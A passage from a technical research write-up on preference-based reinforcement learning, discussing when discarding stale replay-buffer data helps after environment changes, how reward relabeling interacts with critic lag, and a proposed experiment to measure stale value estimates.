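Forgetting helped after a large permanent change, but hurt when the old conditions returned or when nothing changed. It also hurt after a smaller permanent change: with the motors at 60% strength, the agent that forgot did 154 points worse than the one that didn't.

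Yang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose an agent estimates one property of the environment from N noisy observations, each with noise variance σ². A fraction ρ of them are stale and are off by M on average. Using only the newest w observations, of which a fraction ρ_w are stale, reduces the squared error by

(ρ² − ρ_w²) M² − σ² (1/w − 1/N)

The first term is the benefit of removing wrong data, and the second is the harm from having less data. With 100,000 observations, half of them stale, and a clean window of 10,000, forgetting helps once M exceeds about 0.02σ. The walker's motors had to lose between 40% and 50% of their strength before forgetting helped. The formula therefore gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the value of old data, probably because a network has to learn about many situations, each with only a few observations.

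These changes affected the walker's body, so an old transition recorded a next state that the same action would no longer produce. Refitting the reward model leaves the stored next states valid, so M is zero for the next state. Relabeling corrects the stored reward, so M is also zero for the reward if the reward model is accurate. The formula then contains only the penalty for having less data, so forgetting can only hurt. The closest match in the table is therefore the row with no change, where forgetting lowered the score by 201 points.

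Performance also depends on which transitions the buffer holds, not just how many. In separate runs with the motors at half strength, a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history led to a return of 128, compared with 220 for the full buffer and 288 for the newest 10,000. Clearing the buffer once, at the moment of change, and then keeping everything gave the highest return, 425. A robot that learns from preferences and has a worn motor might also need its buffer cleared, since relabeling would leave outdated next states in place.

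Even after relabeling, the reward model may be less accurate on old behaviour than on new, in which case M isn't quite zero. QPA's results suggest giving recent transitions more weight for this reason, but QPA also drew half of each batch from the full buffer. Old transitions can even become more useful after a refit. If an early reward model scored long strides badly and a later one scores them well, relabeling turns the few long strides from the start of training into examples of good behaviour. A short window would have discarded them.

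The size of these effects may not carry over to PEBBLE, because DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment from its buffer, while PEBBLE's critic uses the stored next states directly. Yang and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, which also learns a model. Forgetting made almost no difference to TD-MPC2 after motor damage (+8, with a standard error of 15), but lowered its score by 123 points when the old conditions kept returning. Throwing away useful data hurt more consistently than throwing away bad data helped.

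### An experiment that would separate the views

Nobody has measured stale value directly, and this is the main difficulty. An agent's return also depends on every other fault in the agent, and comparing the critic's estimates with the true return includes the reward model's errors. It would be better to compare the critic with the one the agent would have if it had been trained only on the current reward model's rewards.

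At each refit, the experimenter would relabel the buffer, freeze a copy of the current policy and train a fresh critic for that policy until its values settled. A second fresh critic would train on the same transitions with their labels from the previous reward model. Call their values Q_new and Q_old, and the values of the agent's own critic Q_live. The share of the old values that remains is

κ = Σ (Q_live − Q_new)(Q_old − Q_new) / Σ (Q_old − Q_new)²

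where the sums run over a fixed set of test states and actions. If a hop was worth 50 under the old reward and is worth 20 under the new one, a live estimate of 35 gives κ = 0.5. Just after the refit κ should be close to 1, and it should fall as the critic trains. Ordinary errors that have nothing to do with the old reward mostly cancel out of κ, but they still show up in the total gap between Q_live and Q_new.

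The policy has to stay the same for this comparison, so the simplest version would train a copy of the live critic with the policy frozen. The experimenter would need new reference critics at every checkpoint to follow the real agent, because its policy changes.

The gap in values between the live and fresh critics can be large without affecting behaviour, because an offset shared by all actions doesn't change their ranking. The experimenter should therefore also sample several actions in each test state and count how often the two critics rank a pair of them differently. Two fresh critics with different random starting weights will also disagree about some pairs, and the live critic's disagreement should be compared with theirs.

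The experiment would compare agents in eight conditions: with and without relabeling, with and without a critic reset at each refit, and with two kinds of refit. One kind is an ordinary refit on new comparisons. The other is a control that only adds 0.1 to every predicted reward. Episodes in the task never end early, so this addition doesn't change the correct ranking of actions.

The views make different predictions for agents that relabel:

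| View | Ordinary refit | Critic reset | Control refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling is enough | κ and ranking errors fall to the baseline well before the next refit | No benefit, or a temporary loss | Values lag, but rankings and returns barely change |
| The value function lags | κ is still large at the next refit, and many rankings still follow the old reward | Helps after large refits, if the new critic learns quickly enough | Values lag; rankings may suffer while the correction spreads |
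| The networks need resets | A gap to the fresh critic remains even after long training on fixed labels | Closes the gap | The same gap remains, because it doesn't depend on new preferences |
| Old experience and overestimation matter more | κ is small, but the live and fresh critics both overrate the policy | Little lasting benefit | Little effect on behaviour |

The period after the last refit would best distinguish a lag from lasting damage to the network, because only a lag should disappear once the reward stops changing. To test the last view, the experimenter would also run the policy in the simulator and compare the critics' estimates with its return under both the learned and the true reward. Agents that compute rewards when they draw transitions should behave like those that relabel, so they don't need separate conditions.

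The control refit should harm agents that don't relabel, because new transitions would have rewards 0.1 higher than old ones for the same behaviour, and the critic would favour whatever the agent had done recently. If agents that relabel kept their rankings after the control and the others did not, this would show that relabeling has a benefit unrelated to better knowledge of the teacher's preferences.

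By the earlier idealised calculation, a reference critic trained from scratch with PEBBLE's slow target network would need about 184,000 gradient steps to reduce a uniform error to 1% of its starting size. A faster target network would reduce the number of steps, and using held-out transitions to decide when to stop training would guard against overfitting.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. PEBBLE's ablation varied relabeling but measured only returns, PoLiCER combined resets with a new way of choosing comparisons, and the papers on MRN and STAR compared their critics with the true reward. Van Seijen and colleagues' grid-world results isolate the harm from slow value updates, but with a table of values instead of a neural network.
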